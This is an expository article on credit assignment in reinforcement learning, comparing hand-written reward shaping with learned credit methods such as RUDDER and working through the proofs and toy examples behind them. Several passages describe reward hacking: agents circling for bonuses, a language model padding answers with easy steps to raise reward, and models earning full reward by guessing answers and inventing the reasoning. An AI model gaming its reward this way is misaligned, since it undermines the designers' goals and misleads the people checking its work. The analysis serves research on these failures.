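# Does learned credit assignment avoid the specification risks of hand shaping?

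## Shaping, credit assignment and the two positions

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more. In many tasks the reward comes late, for example after hundreds of moves in a game or at the last line of a language model's calculation. The agent must then work out which actions earned the result, a problem called credit assignment, and it often learns slowly. Designers have two broad remedies. In hand shaping, a person writes bonus rewards for behaviour that looks like progress. Learned credit assignment uses a model to estimate how much each action contributed to the outcome, and turns those estimates into scores for individual steps.

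A well-known drawback of hand shaping is that the agent may collect the bonus and neglect the task. This is an example of specification risk, the risk that the training reward favours behaviour the designer did not intend. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises the measured reward without achieving what the designer wanted, or in a way that undermines it. They disagree about whether learned credit assignment avoids specification risk. Some hold that it changes only the speed of learning, while others hold that a learned score gives the agent one more thing to exploit.

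### Rewards that come late

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a learned credit method of the same name, illustrates delayed reward with a person who repairs and sells pocket watches. The repairer knows the sale price of a certain brand but must decide whether to take on a watch before knowing what repair and delivery will cost. The account for each watch settles only after delivery. The following figures are invented for illustration. A job makes 30 in fair weather and loses 10 in a storm, which delays delivery. Storms come half the time, and refusing the watch makes 0.

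An episode covers one watch, from decision to settlement. A state is the situation at a given moment, and a policy is the repairer's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode, here 30, −10 or 0. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Here γ is 1, so delay does not reduce rewards.

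A value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. Repairing makes 10 on average and refusing makes 0, so the starting state has a value of 5 for a repairer who chooses by tossing a coin. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state. In this example, it is +5 for repairing and −5 for refusing. These numbers are unknown at the start, and an agent often learns them with a critic, a model that estimates the value function while the policy trains. A policy gradient method then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that turned out well more likely. It measures how well an action turned out using either an estimated advantage or the reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from the current step to the end.

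Suppose the first watch is caught in a storm. The reward-to-go for the decision to repair is −10, so the update wrongly pushes the policy away from repairing. Over many watches the effect of the weather averages out, but a longer task with more chance events needs far more episodes. Temporal-difference learning, which updates each estimate from the next one, avoids some of this noise but introduces bias. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to correct that bias grows exponentially with the delay.

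Language models face the same problem over longer sequences. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for these models, describes the usual set-up. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an outcome reward arrives at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer. A response to a hard competition problem can exceed 30,000 tokens, and a model that uses tools may take more than 100 turns before anyone learns whether it succeeded. Some widely used algorithms give every token in a response the same advantage, so a wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

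### Hand shaping and the bicycle

Shaping trains the agent on a new reward, r′ = r + F, where r is the original reward and F is the bonus. Adding F can change which policy is best. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer player that earns a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it, let go and touch it again.

In a classic real case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to solve two problems at once, balancing a model bicycle and driving it to a goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the first attempts in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In those attempts, progress towards the goal earned a bonus, but moving away from it cost nothing. The agent drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius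 of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no punishment on the way back. Randløv and Alstrøm observed that their reward function had rewarded the circling. The learning algorithm had therefore worked, and the bonus was at fault. They went on to solve the task.

The slides present an analysis that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had published a year after the bicycle paper. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that lack a particular form. In potential-based shaping, which has that form, the designer assigns a score Φ (phi), the potential, to every state, and the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

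F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus equal to the discounted potential of the next state minus that of the current state, does not change which policies are best. It also proves that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best.

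Klassen works through a small version of the bicycle problem. Four positions lie in a row before the goal. Each move between neighbouring positions gives a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, gives 100. Klassen then adds a bonus of 3 for each move between positions that is towards the goal. A step forward now earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back earns −1, for a net gain of 1. Without discounting, the agent can always gain by going back and forth once more, so it never has a reason to finish.

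Assigning potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions, and 9 to the goal, fixes this. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −1 − 3 = −4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonuses. The total reward for the direct route from the first position to the goal rises from 97 to 106, and every other route between them also gains 9, including those with detours. The bonuses cancel except for the difference between the potentials at the two ends, so the ranking of routes does not change.

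### Three forms of learned credit

Learned credit assignment removes the hand-written bonus, but the term covers several procedures with different guarantees. Three forms recur in the literature, and the repairer's stormy job shows how they differ. The first step of the job, the decision to repair, has a reward of 0, and the second, the delivery, has a reward of −10.

Exact redistribution moves an episode's reward between its steps and leaves the episode's total unchanged:

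+10 − 20 = −10.

The decision to repair receives 10, the average profit on a repaired watch, and the delivery receives the loss caused by the storm. In fair weather, the delivery receives 20 instead, for a total of 30. The decision receives 10 in either case, so the agent no longer needs many episodes to learn that repairing is profitable. To find these numbers, Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a model to predict the return from the sequence of states and actions, then reward each step with the change it causes in the prediction.

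The changes in a prediction add up to the predicted return, which may differ from the actual one, so redistribution preserves the total exactly only if the method also distributes the remaining error. Redistribution can also change an algorithm's updates even when the total stays the same. At the delivery step, the reward-to-go moves from −10 to −20, but at the decision it stays at −10, because the reward-to-go from the first step is always the whole return. An algorithm benefits from redistribution at the decision only if it evaluates the decision by something else, such as the redistributed reward itself. One version of RUDDER does this by using the redistributed reward where a policy gradient method would normally use the expected return.

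A learned replacement reward is a model's estimate of step rewards that takes the place of the true reward:

+12 − 17 = −5.

The job lost 10, but the policy trains on a loss of 5. The effect of this error depends on which episodes the model gets wrong. If it overstates every episode's return by 5, all policies gain equally and their ranking stays the same. If it overstates only jobs that end in a storm, training pushes the policy towards shipping in storms, and the sum includes no true reward to correct this.

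An added learned reward keeps the outcome reward and puts a model's step scores on top, without forcing them to cancel. If the model gives 4 points each to two pieces of work that look careful, the stormy job comes to

−10 + 4 + 4 = −2.

The true loss is still in the sum, but extra steps can outweigh it. If polishing the case counts as careful work, five polishes turn the result into −10 + 5 × 4 = +10, and a job that lost money scores as well as the average repair. As in the bicycle example, the agent can collect a bonus repeatedly with no matching penalty, but here a model assigns the bonus instead of the designer. A process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a language model's answer, can be used this way in training.

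Zhang's survey similarly distinguishes 56 core methods, which change how a signal derived from the outcome reaches individual actions, from 13 neighbouring papers, on reward shaping among other topics, which supply a similar signal without estimating responsibility for the outcome. Zhang also warns against treating every step score as a measure of cause. In Zhang's view, scores from a critic, a process reward model or a language model acting as judge are only proxies until someone calibrates them against what happens when the agent takes a different action or continues from the same point.

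### What each side claims

Arjona-Medina and colleagues hold the first position. They argue that redistributing reward does not change the expected return of any policy, so the best policies stay the same (the next section covers their theorem). A poor redistribution still permits correct learning, and a good one makes it much faster. In 2024, Chan and colleagues took a similar view of Attention Based Credit, which spreads the score for a language model's whole answer over its tokens.

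The bicycle example shows the appeal of this argument. If the only reward is for arriving, an agent that circles its starting point receives none, and its redistributed credits must also add up to zero, so it gains nothing by circling. No designer has to guess what progress looks like. However, Arjona-Medina and colleagues' algorithm keeps changing the redistribution as it learns, and they describe this as a kind of shaping. They also concede that convergence to a best policy is difficult to prove, since training may settle on a policy that is only locally stable. The redistribution can therefore leave the best policy unchanged without ensuring that training reaches it.

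Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) take the opposing view in *CAPO*. They write about language models trained on a checkable outcome, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and argue that simple methods succeed because they depend on little besides the check. When a method uses an auxiliary model to assign finer credit, they argue, the policy can learn to exploit that model's errors, often at the expense of true performance. They apply this argument to process reward models, Attention Based Credit, and even the critic in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy gradient algorithm.

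That criticism applies to some of these methods more than others. An added learned reward changes what the policy is rewarded for, so a systematic error in it can reward bad behaviour throughout training. A critic only estimates the reward that the policy will collect. Its errors can send updates in the wrong direction, sometimes badly, but it keeps training on actual returns, which corrects its estimates. Exact redistribution is more like a critic, because the model's errors change which steps receive credit but not the total for the episode.

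Xie and colleagues' alternative also uses an auxiliary model, a general-purpose language model that reads each answer and marks the wrong steps. The tokens in those steps lose part of their reward. With their example weights, 2 for the outcome and 1 for the penalty, a token in a correct answer gets 2 if its step is sound and 2 − 1 = 1 if it is not. They expect less reward hacking because the auxiliary model judges only whether a step is correct and does not predict whether it will lead to success. Reward hacking still occurred when they set the penalty too high. The trained model wrote longer answers full of easy, correct steps, which raised its reward per token, but its final answers got worse. They therefore give the outcome more weight than the penalty.

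The two positions are therefore partly about different procedures. The first depends on the total reward staying the same, which exact redistribution ensures by definition. The second is strongest where nothing keeps the total fixed. They disagree directly about methods whose designers claim to preserve the total but whose models do so only approximately in practice.

### New flaws and old ones

Arguments about whether a dense signal (a reward or score at many steps instead of only at the end) is safe often treat two questions as one. The first is whether the signal adds a new flaw by rewarding behaviour that the outcome reward would not have rewarded. The five polishes are an example. The second is whether the signal leads training sooner to flaws that the outcome reward already had.

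Outcome rewards have flaws. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy gap as the difference between what the designer wants and what the reward measures. Even an automatic check of a mathematical answer leaves such a gap, because it rewards the final answer and ignores how the model reached it. A model can earn full reward by guessing the right answer and inventing the reasoning.

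Suppose a guess of this kind earns a reward of 1. An exact redistribution might give 0.9 to the guess and 0.1 to the other steps. The total and the best policies are unchanged, so the redistribution adds no flaw. But the guess now gets most of the credit directly, so the model may learn to guess from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues note that a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality early in training, and that strong optimisation later pushes the policy into regions where it no longer does. If so, a method that only speeds up learning could reach those regions earlier. This is an inference, and a proof that the best policies are unchanged cannot settle it, because such a proof takes the outcome reward as given.

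The two questions need different measurements. A new flaw shows up when the dense score rises while the outcome reward stalls or falls. Detecting flaws in the outcome reward itself requires an independent measure of what the designer wanted, such as a human check of the reasoning. For these flaws, a fair test compares agents at the same outcome reward as well as at the same number of training steps. An agent that learns twice as fast may look worse at step 1,000 only because it has already reached the stage that the slower one will reach at step 2,000.

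## Proofs about exact redistribution

The claim that redistribution changes only the speed of learning rests on comparing an episode's total reward before and after the change. Ng and colleagues' theorem about potential-based shaping and the main theorem behind RUDDER both follow from this kind of comparison.

### Why the potentials cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and stops at sₙ. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the first reward and γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) to the second. The return discounts the second reward by γ, so the second bonus contributes −γΦ(s₁), which cancels the +γΦ(s₁) from the first. The same happens at every state along the way, until only the two ends are left:

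shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

No action can change the starting state, so the term Φ(s₀) shifts the return of every policy equally. The agent's actions do help decide where the episode ends, so the potential of the final state can shift some policies' returns more than others. Grześ (2017) gives an example with two possible endings in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the state before them has a potential of 0. With shaping, the worse ending gives a return of 1,000γ and the better one gives 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

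Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero at the state where an episode stops. The two endings then earn 0 and 100 again. A state can keep its usual potential in episodes that only pass through it. In earlier work, Grześ had suggested setting the last bonus to zero, but that is not enough, because the states just before the two endings could also differ in potential.

The condition matters when episodes can end in different places. In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, the goal has a potential of 9, which violates the condition. But there is only one goal and no discounting, so every route to it gains the same amount.

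If the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the final term shrinks to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can still look rewarding, because the individual bonuses around it may all be positive. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent that stands still in a state with a potential of −10 receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step. Discounted over an endless episode, these bonuses add up to 10. But an agent that moves at once to a state with a potential of 0 and stays there receives the same 10 in its first step, so the bonuses give no advantage to standing still.

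Ng and colleagues proved their theorem by a different route, which Klassen sets out. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return after taking that action and then following a given policy. For the best policy, the Bellman equation relates the Q-values of neighbouring states: each one equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, whose Q-values are

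Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The offset is the same for every action in a state, so it does not change their ranking. The identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. (Without discounting, it requires a potential of zero at the end, as in Grześ's analysis.) Klassen adds that if each state's potential equals its value under the best policy, the shaped task has an optimal value of zero everywhere. Learning would then be easy, since the agent would see each action's worth immediately, but the designer would need to know the original task's optimal values in advance.

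A learned model usually takes the whole episode so far as input, not only the current state. The argument still holds when the potential depends on all the states visited so far, because the potential after one step is still the potential before the next, so the terms cancel as before. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) uses potentials of this kind, which depend, for example, on how many subgoals the agent has reached.

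### Return-equivalence and Theorem 1

Arjona-Medina and colleagues begin by asking, more generally, when two reward schemes are interchangeable. They consider tasks in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, as usual, but the reward may depend on anything earlier in the episode. Two such tasks are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if every complete sequence of states and actions also has the same expected return in both.

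A reward redistribution, in their definition, is a fixed procedure that takes each complete sequence and spreads either its return or its expected return over the steps. For example, if the same states and actions lead to a return of 10 or 20 with equal probability, the procedure may distribute 15 each time. The total then differs from the actual return in any one episode, but matches it on average.

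Their Theorem 1 is that redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged. Changing the rewards does not change how states follow one another, so a given policy produces each sequence with the same probability as before. Each sequence also has the same expected return as before. A policy's expected return is the average of these returns, weighted by these probabilities, so it stays the same for every policy, and the same policies remain the best.

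This proof requires only that the credits add up to the original return, so it does not depend on the quality of the credit model. A procedure that assigned random credits to the early steps and put the remainder on the last one would satisfy the theorem just as a good model would.

Return-equivalence preserves every policy's expected return, so the best policy within any restricted class stays the same, whether the restriction comes from the size of a network or from what the agent can observe. Preserving only the optimal policy would not guarantee this. Suppose a change of rewards turns three policies' expected returns from 10, 6 and 5 into 10, 5 and 6. The best policy is the same, but an agent whose neural network is too small to represent it would now choose the policy that was originally the worst. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) states the theorem for tasks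 in which the agent sees only part of the state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that potential-based shaping preserves the whole ordering of policies, since it shifts every policy's value by the same amount.

Under exact redistribution, then, circling on the bicycle earns nothing extra, however badly the model misjudges individual steps. This guarantee no longer holds if the totals change. *RREDCoT* (2026), which redistributes reward over segments of a language model's reasoning, argues that several variants of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) have this problem. GRPO is an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. The variants weight an answer's tokens unequally without meeting the condition of return-equivalence, so according to the paper they change the best policy.

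### Theorem 2 and the ideal step reward

Theorem 1 permits any split of the return, and Theorem 2 identifies the one that makes learning easiest. Theorem 2 applies to tasks that give reward only at the end of the episode, and to one policy at a time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal for that policy if, after any state and action, the expected sum of the remaining credits is zero. The agent can then judge an action by its immediate credit, without estimating future credits.

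They consider redistributions in which the credit for a step depends only on that step and the one before it. Such a redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected credit is the difference between successive Q-values of the original task:

expected credit at step t = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

To see why, suppose that after any step t the expected sum of the remaining credits is zero. The credits so far must then add up to the expected return for the whole episode, which is Q(sₜ, aₜ). Subtracting the same equation for the previous step gives the difference in the formula. Conversely, if every credit has this form, the credits after step t cancel to leave the final reward minus Q(sₜ, aₜ), which has an expected value of zero by the definition of a Q-value.

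When the outcome reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Q-value is the probability of success, so the ideal credit for an action is the change in that probability. An action that raises it from 0.5 to 0.7 receives a credit of 0.2. *Align-RUDDER* (2020), a later method that learns from a few demonstrations, extends part of the theorem to credits that depend on a longer history.

The theorem shows that the redistribution has to keep changing, because the ideal credits depend on the policy's Q-values, which change as the policy improves. The old split still preserves every policy's return, but later credits no longer average to zero, so an agent that looks only at immediate credit may be misled. Theorem 1 applies to any split that preserves the totals, but the promised fast learning depends on a split that fits the current policy.

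### A repair job with a faulty model

In practice nobody knows the Q-values, so RUDDER uses the changes in its model's predictions instead. To cover any gap between these credits and the actual return, Arjona-Medina and colleagues add one more reward after the last step:

compensation = actual return − sum of the credits.

An invented example shows what this term does. A repairer inspects a watch, repairs it and reassembles it. The reward is 1 if the watch is still running a month later and 0 otherwise. The repairer can choose a quick patch, which lasts in 40% of cases, or a full overhaul, which lasts in 70%. The model predicts a reward of 0.5 after the inspection. With the patch, the prediction rises to 0.8 after the repair and 0.9 after reassembly. With the overhaul, it rises to 0.6 and then 0.7. The final prediction is correct for the overhaul but far too high for the patch.

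| | Patch | Overhaul |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for inspection | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credit for repair | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Credit for reassembly | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total without compensation | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average compensation | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average total with compensation | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Without compensation, a patched watch earns 0.9 whether or not it runs. The credits then act as a learned replacement reward, and the best policy under it is to patch every watch. With compensation, a patch that lasts adds 0.1 and one that fails subtracts 0.9, for an average of 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.5. The average totals return to the true success rates, so the overhaul is again the better choice.

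The average compensation for the overhaul is zero because the model's last prediction is correct. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that a perfect model would need no compensation, but that early in training it is impossible to tell whether a gap between prediction and outcome comes from a bad model or from chance, so leaving the compensation out is risky when the model is likely to be worst.

Compensation does not, however, repair the credit for the repair step itself. The patch still receives 0.3 there and the overhaul only 0.1. Whether training goes the right way depends on the number that the algorithm uses to judge the choice. From the repair step onwards, the reward-to-go for the patch is

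0.3 + 0.1 + (outcome − 0.9) = outcome − 0.5,

and for the overhaul it is

0.1 + 0.1 + (outcome − 0.7) = outcome − 0.5.

On average these come to −0.1 and 0.2, which is the right order. An algorithm that uses only the immediate credit compares 0.3 with 0.1 and learns to patch, even though every total is unchanged.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe some methods that assume the redistribution is already optimal and use only the immediate credit, and another that drops this assumption and also estimates the credits still to come. In this example, the later credits average −0.4 after a patch and 0.1 after an overhaul, and adding them to the immediate credits gives −0.1 and 0.2, as before. But the agent then has to estimate the future again, which redistribution was meant to make unnecessary.

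So judging an action by its immediate credit speeds up learning the most but also gives the model's errors the most influence, a trade-off that Theorem 1 does not show. If a policy gradient method uses the full reward-to-go, the model's prediction before the choice (0.5 in the example) serves only as a baseline, which is a number that does not depend on the action and is subtracted from the return. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) prove the corresponding result for shaping in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showing that the potential acts as a baseline in a policy gradient. A good baseline reduces noise, but a critic can provide one without redistribution.

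The compensation term is also closely related to Grześ's condition on the final potential. If the model's prediction is the potential, setting the potential to zero at the end cancels all the credit assigned so far, and the outcome reward replaces it. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses this form to train language models in conversation. It sets the potential to zero before the first turn and after the last, with no discounting, so the final turn receives the outcome minus the credit already assigned.

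### Is shaping a special case of redistribution?

Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue in their appendix that potential-based shaping is a special case of redistribution. They are right that if the potentials at both ends of the episode are zero, the shaping rewards add up to zero and the return is unchanged, as the definition requires. They are also right that adding new first and last states to the task, each with zero potential, always achieves this.

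They also offer a way to do without these extra states. For an episode of n steps, they subtract from every potential the quantity

c = (Φ(first) − γⁿΦ(last)) / (1 − γⁿ),

which makes the shaping rewards add up to zero. The algebra is correct for any single episode. The difficulty is that the appendix treats c as a constant, although it depends on where the episode ends.

Grześ's two endings show the consequence. Let γ be 0.9 and let the choice take one step. For the ending that pays 0, c is (0 − 900)/0.1 = −9,000. For the ending that pays 100, c is (0 − 9)/0.1 = −90. If each ending uses its own c, both bonuses vanish and the agent gets the correct returns of 0 and 100. But the potential of the starting state is then 9,000 or 90, depending on an action the agent has not yet taken. If both endings use −90, the returns become 891 and 100, and the agent again prefers the worse ending. No other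 shared value of c would help, because it would change both returns by the same amount.

Without discounting, the formula fails because its divisor is zero, and subtracting a constant from every potential does not change any of the bonuses. This case matters most for RUDDER because its learning algorithms assume γ = 1. The appendix's claim therefore holds when the final potential is zero or when the agent cannot change the final term, but the correction by c does not extend the claim to tasks with several endings.

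*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains a result in the opposite direction. If a reward depends only on the current transition, and a change to it shifts the return of every trajectory from a given state by the same amount, then that change must be potential-based shaping. On this view, RUDDER extends shaping by letting the reward for a step depend on other parts of the episode, which also makes a new kind of error possible.

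### Credit that depends on later actions

The definition of redistribution allows the credit for a step to depend on what happens afterwards, so a model can use the whole finished episode to set the credit for the opening move. The following example, which is derived here and does not appear in the papers discussed so far, shows that such a split can lead training in the wrong direction even when every episode's total is unchanged.

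An episode has two steps. The first is always the same. At the second, the agent chooses action A, which gives a return of 1.0, or action B, which gives 0.8. A model splits each return between the two steps as follows.

| | Credit for step one | Credit for step two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Agent chooses B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

This is an exact redistribution, so Theorem 1 applies and always choosing A is still the best policy. But an algorithm that judges the choice by its reward-to-go compares 0.1 with 0.7 and moves towards B.

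Let p be the probability of choosing A. The expected return is 1.0p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.2p, so raising p improves it at a rate of 0.2. An update based on the reward-to-go at step two uses 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 instead. It is off by 0.8 because the reward-to-go leaves out the difference between the credits for step one, 0.9 − 0.1. If training continues in this way, p falls to zero and the agent earns only 0.8. The agent that circled on its bicycle collected extra training reward, but this one ends up with less under both reward schemes.

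Most algorithms ignore past rewards. The usual explanation, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that an action cannot influence rewards that came before it, so removing them reduces noise without changing the expected update. *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (Siboni, 2026) derives the rule by treating each reward separately. The expected value of a reward depends only on the part of the episode that leads up to it, so later actions contribute nothing to its gradient. In the example, the credit for step one depends on the action at step two, so the premise that a reward depends only on what leads up to it is false.

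Arjona-Medina and colleagues define a causal redistribution as one in which the expected credit for a step, given the whole episode, depends only on the states and actions up to and including that step. This condition prevents the error because the first step is the same whether the agent later chooses A or B, so its expected credit must be the same number, x, in both cases. To keep the totals unchanged, step two must then receive 1.0 − x after A and 0.8 − x after B, which is 0.2 more after A than after B for any x.

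The same reasoning works for longer episodes:

expected reward-to-go after an action = expected return after that action − expected credits already paid.

Under a causal redistribution, the credits already given depend only on what happened before the action, so they are the same for every action available then. Differences in remaining credit between actions therefore equal the true differences in return. In a policy gradient, the subtracted credits again act as a baseline and leave the expected update unchanged.

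Immediate credits can be inaccurate even when the split is causal. The patched watch, for example, received too much credit at the repair step under a causal split. Causality does protect algorithms that count all the credit from the current step to the end, including the compensation.

The A/B split can arise from look-ahead advice, a variant of shaping in which the potential depends on the action as well as the state, so the bonus for a step depends on the next action. If A has a potential of 0.9 and B has a potential of 0.1 at step two, with zero potential at the start and the end and no discounting, step one receives 0.9 or 0.1 and step two receives 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 or 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. These are exactly the values in the table above. Arjona-Medina and colleagues observe that look-ahead advice is not causal and cannot be used directly to select actions. Adding the potential back when choosing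 an action fixes this, giving 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 for A and 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 for B.

RUDDER itself has a variant with the same weakness. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also experimented with a uniform compensation, which divides the prediction error equally among all the steps, so the credit for the first step depends on how the episode ends. Suppose the repairer chooses between patch and overhaul at the last of three steps. The model predicts 0.5 before the choice, 0.9 after the patch and 0.7 after the overhaul, and the true success rates are 40% and 70% as before. The immediate credits are 0.4 and 0.2. If the whole compensation comes at the end, the patch averages 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and the overhaul 0.2. With uniform compensation, only a third of the error falls on the last step, and the rest falls on steps before the choice. The patch then averages 0.4 − 0.5/3, or about 0.23, which is more than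 the overhaul's 0.2.

A model with no error on average would avoid this, so the flaw should matter less as predictions improve. But it shows that the correction's placement matters as well as its size.

The method for extracting credit from the model matters for the same reason. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer differences between successive predictions to integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Those two techniques trace a finished prediction back to its inputs and use information from later in the episode. They object mainly that the resulting rewards vary more. The A/B example shows a more serious problem, which is that such credits can bias the reward-to-go, and collecting more episodes would not remove the bias.

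Some designers build the causal condition into the model. *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) assigns credit among cooperating agents using an attention network, which weighs different parts of an episode against one another. A mask blocks everything after the current time step, so later events cannot affect the credit for earlier ones.

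### What return-equivalence leaves open

Return-equivalence preserves the outcome reward's entire ranking of policies, so if the outcome reward wrongly ranks bad behaviour highly, the redistributed reward does too.

Discounting is a more technical gap, because moving a reward to an earlier step raises its discounted value even when the undiscounted sum stays the same. Suppose that action A at the first step leads to a reward of 1.0 at the third step, while action B leads to 0.9. With γ = 0.9, rewards at the third step are multiplied by 0.81, so A is worth 0.81 and B is worth 0.729. If a redistribution moves B's reward to the first step and leaves A's where it was, B is worth 0.9 and A is still worth 0.81, so B now ranks higher. This redistribution is causal, because the first action already determines which reward will follow.

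The solution is to preserve discounted totals. *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* (2026) divides an episode into segments and requires the redistributed rewards in each one to have the same discounted sum as the originals. The paper proves that every policy then keeps its value. In the example, the redistribution would have to assign a reward of 0.729 at the first step instead of 0.9. Theorem 1's guarantee does not cover an algorithm that preserves only undiscounted totals and then trains with a discount factor below 1.

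The theorem also applies to true expected returns, whereas a training algorithm works with estimates. A critic trained on redistributed rewards has to learn their values from a limited number of episodes and adjust whenever the credit model changes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that redistribution may introduce disturbing, spurious reward signals. The next section uses bounds on estimation error to examine how far errors in a learned reward can move the policy.

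Finally, two return-equivalent reward schemes rank all policies identically but can still produce different updates during training, as the A/B example shows. Some newer papers therefore make claims about the updates themselves. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that its redistribution preserves both the best policies and the direction of each agent's policy gradient. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) credits each action with its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of one participant's contribution to a joint result. It proves that weighting each action by this credit gives the same expected policy gradient as weighting every action by the outcome.

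The Shapley paper concludes that any policy gradient algorithm will converge to the same optimal policy on the redistributed rewards. An equal expected gradient does not ensure this, because training can settle on a policy that is only locally optimal. Updates are also estimated from a limited number of episodes, and redistribution changes the noise in those updates, so two runs with the same expected gradient can end at different policies.

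## Proofs about learned estimates of step rewards

RUDDER's compensation term makes an episode's step rewards sum to its true return, whatever its model predicts. Many methods have no such term and train the policy only on a fitted model's step rewards. Return-equivalence then fails, and the policy maximises the sum of the predicted rewards instead of the true return. The two may agree closely on training episodes but differ widely on others, so any guarantee depends on how well the model predicts the returns of episodes the new policy produces.

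In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) fit step rewards that add up to roughly the observed return and train the agent on them instead of the environment's reward. They call the fitting problem ill-posed, because the data contain far fewer episode totals than steps. A return of 1 over 100 steps is consistent with 0.01 on every step, 1 on any single step, or +5 on one step and −4 on another.

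### A bound on the error

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study how far such a model can mislead a policy. Their agent learns from a fixed set of episodes that one policy, the data policy, has collected. Each record gives the states, the actions and the total reward, but no step rewards. Least squares then picks, from a set of candidate reward functions, the one whose sums best match the recorded totals. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

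|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C(π) × ln(N/δ) / n).

On the left, J(π) is the policy's true expected return, and Ĵ(π) is the return the fitted model predicts for it. On the right, H is the number of steps in an episode, n is the number of recorded episodes, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails.

The coverage coefficient, C(π), is the largest ratio, over all steps and state-action pairs, of the probability that π reaches the pair to the probability that the data policy reaches it. If the data policy takes a shortcut in 1% of episodes and π takes it every time, C(π) is at least 100. The error bound grows with the square root of C(π), so it is at least 10 times as large as it would be if C(π) were 1, and offsetting that would take at least 100 times as many episodes. If the data policy never takes the shortcut, C(π) is infinite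 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

An invented one-step example shows why a small training error does not guarantee a good policy. Most actions return 0.5, but one returns 0. The model predicts 0.8 for that action and is correct about the rest. The data policy takes the bad action once in 10,000 episodes, so the model's mean squared error is only 0.8² / 10,000 = 0.000064. A policy that maximises the model's reward takes the bad action every time and gets 0 instead of 0.5. The coverage coefficient is 10,000, and √(10,000 × 0.000064) = 0.8, which equals the model's error on the new policy's episodes.

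The theorem also requires that true totals lie between 0 and 1, that the true reward function be among the candidates, and that the reward for a step depend only on the current state and action. The constants in the proof are large. With 10 steps, a coverage coefficient of 10, 1,000 candidates and a 5% risk of failure, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes more than a trillion episodes. The theorem is therefore mainly useful for showing how the error grows.

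Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from true step rewards, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with H. If they are right, a designer with good coverage does not need people to label individual steps.

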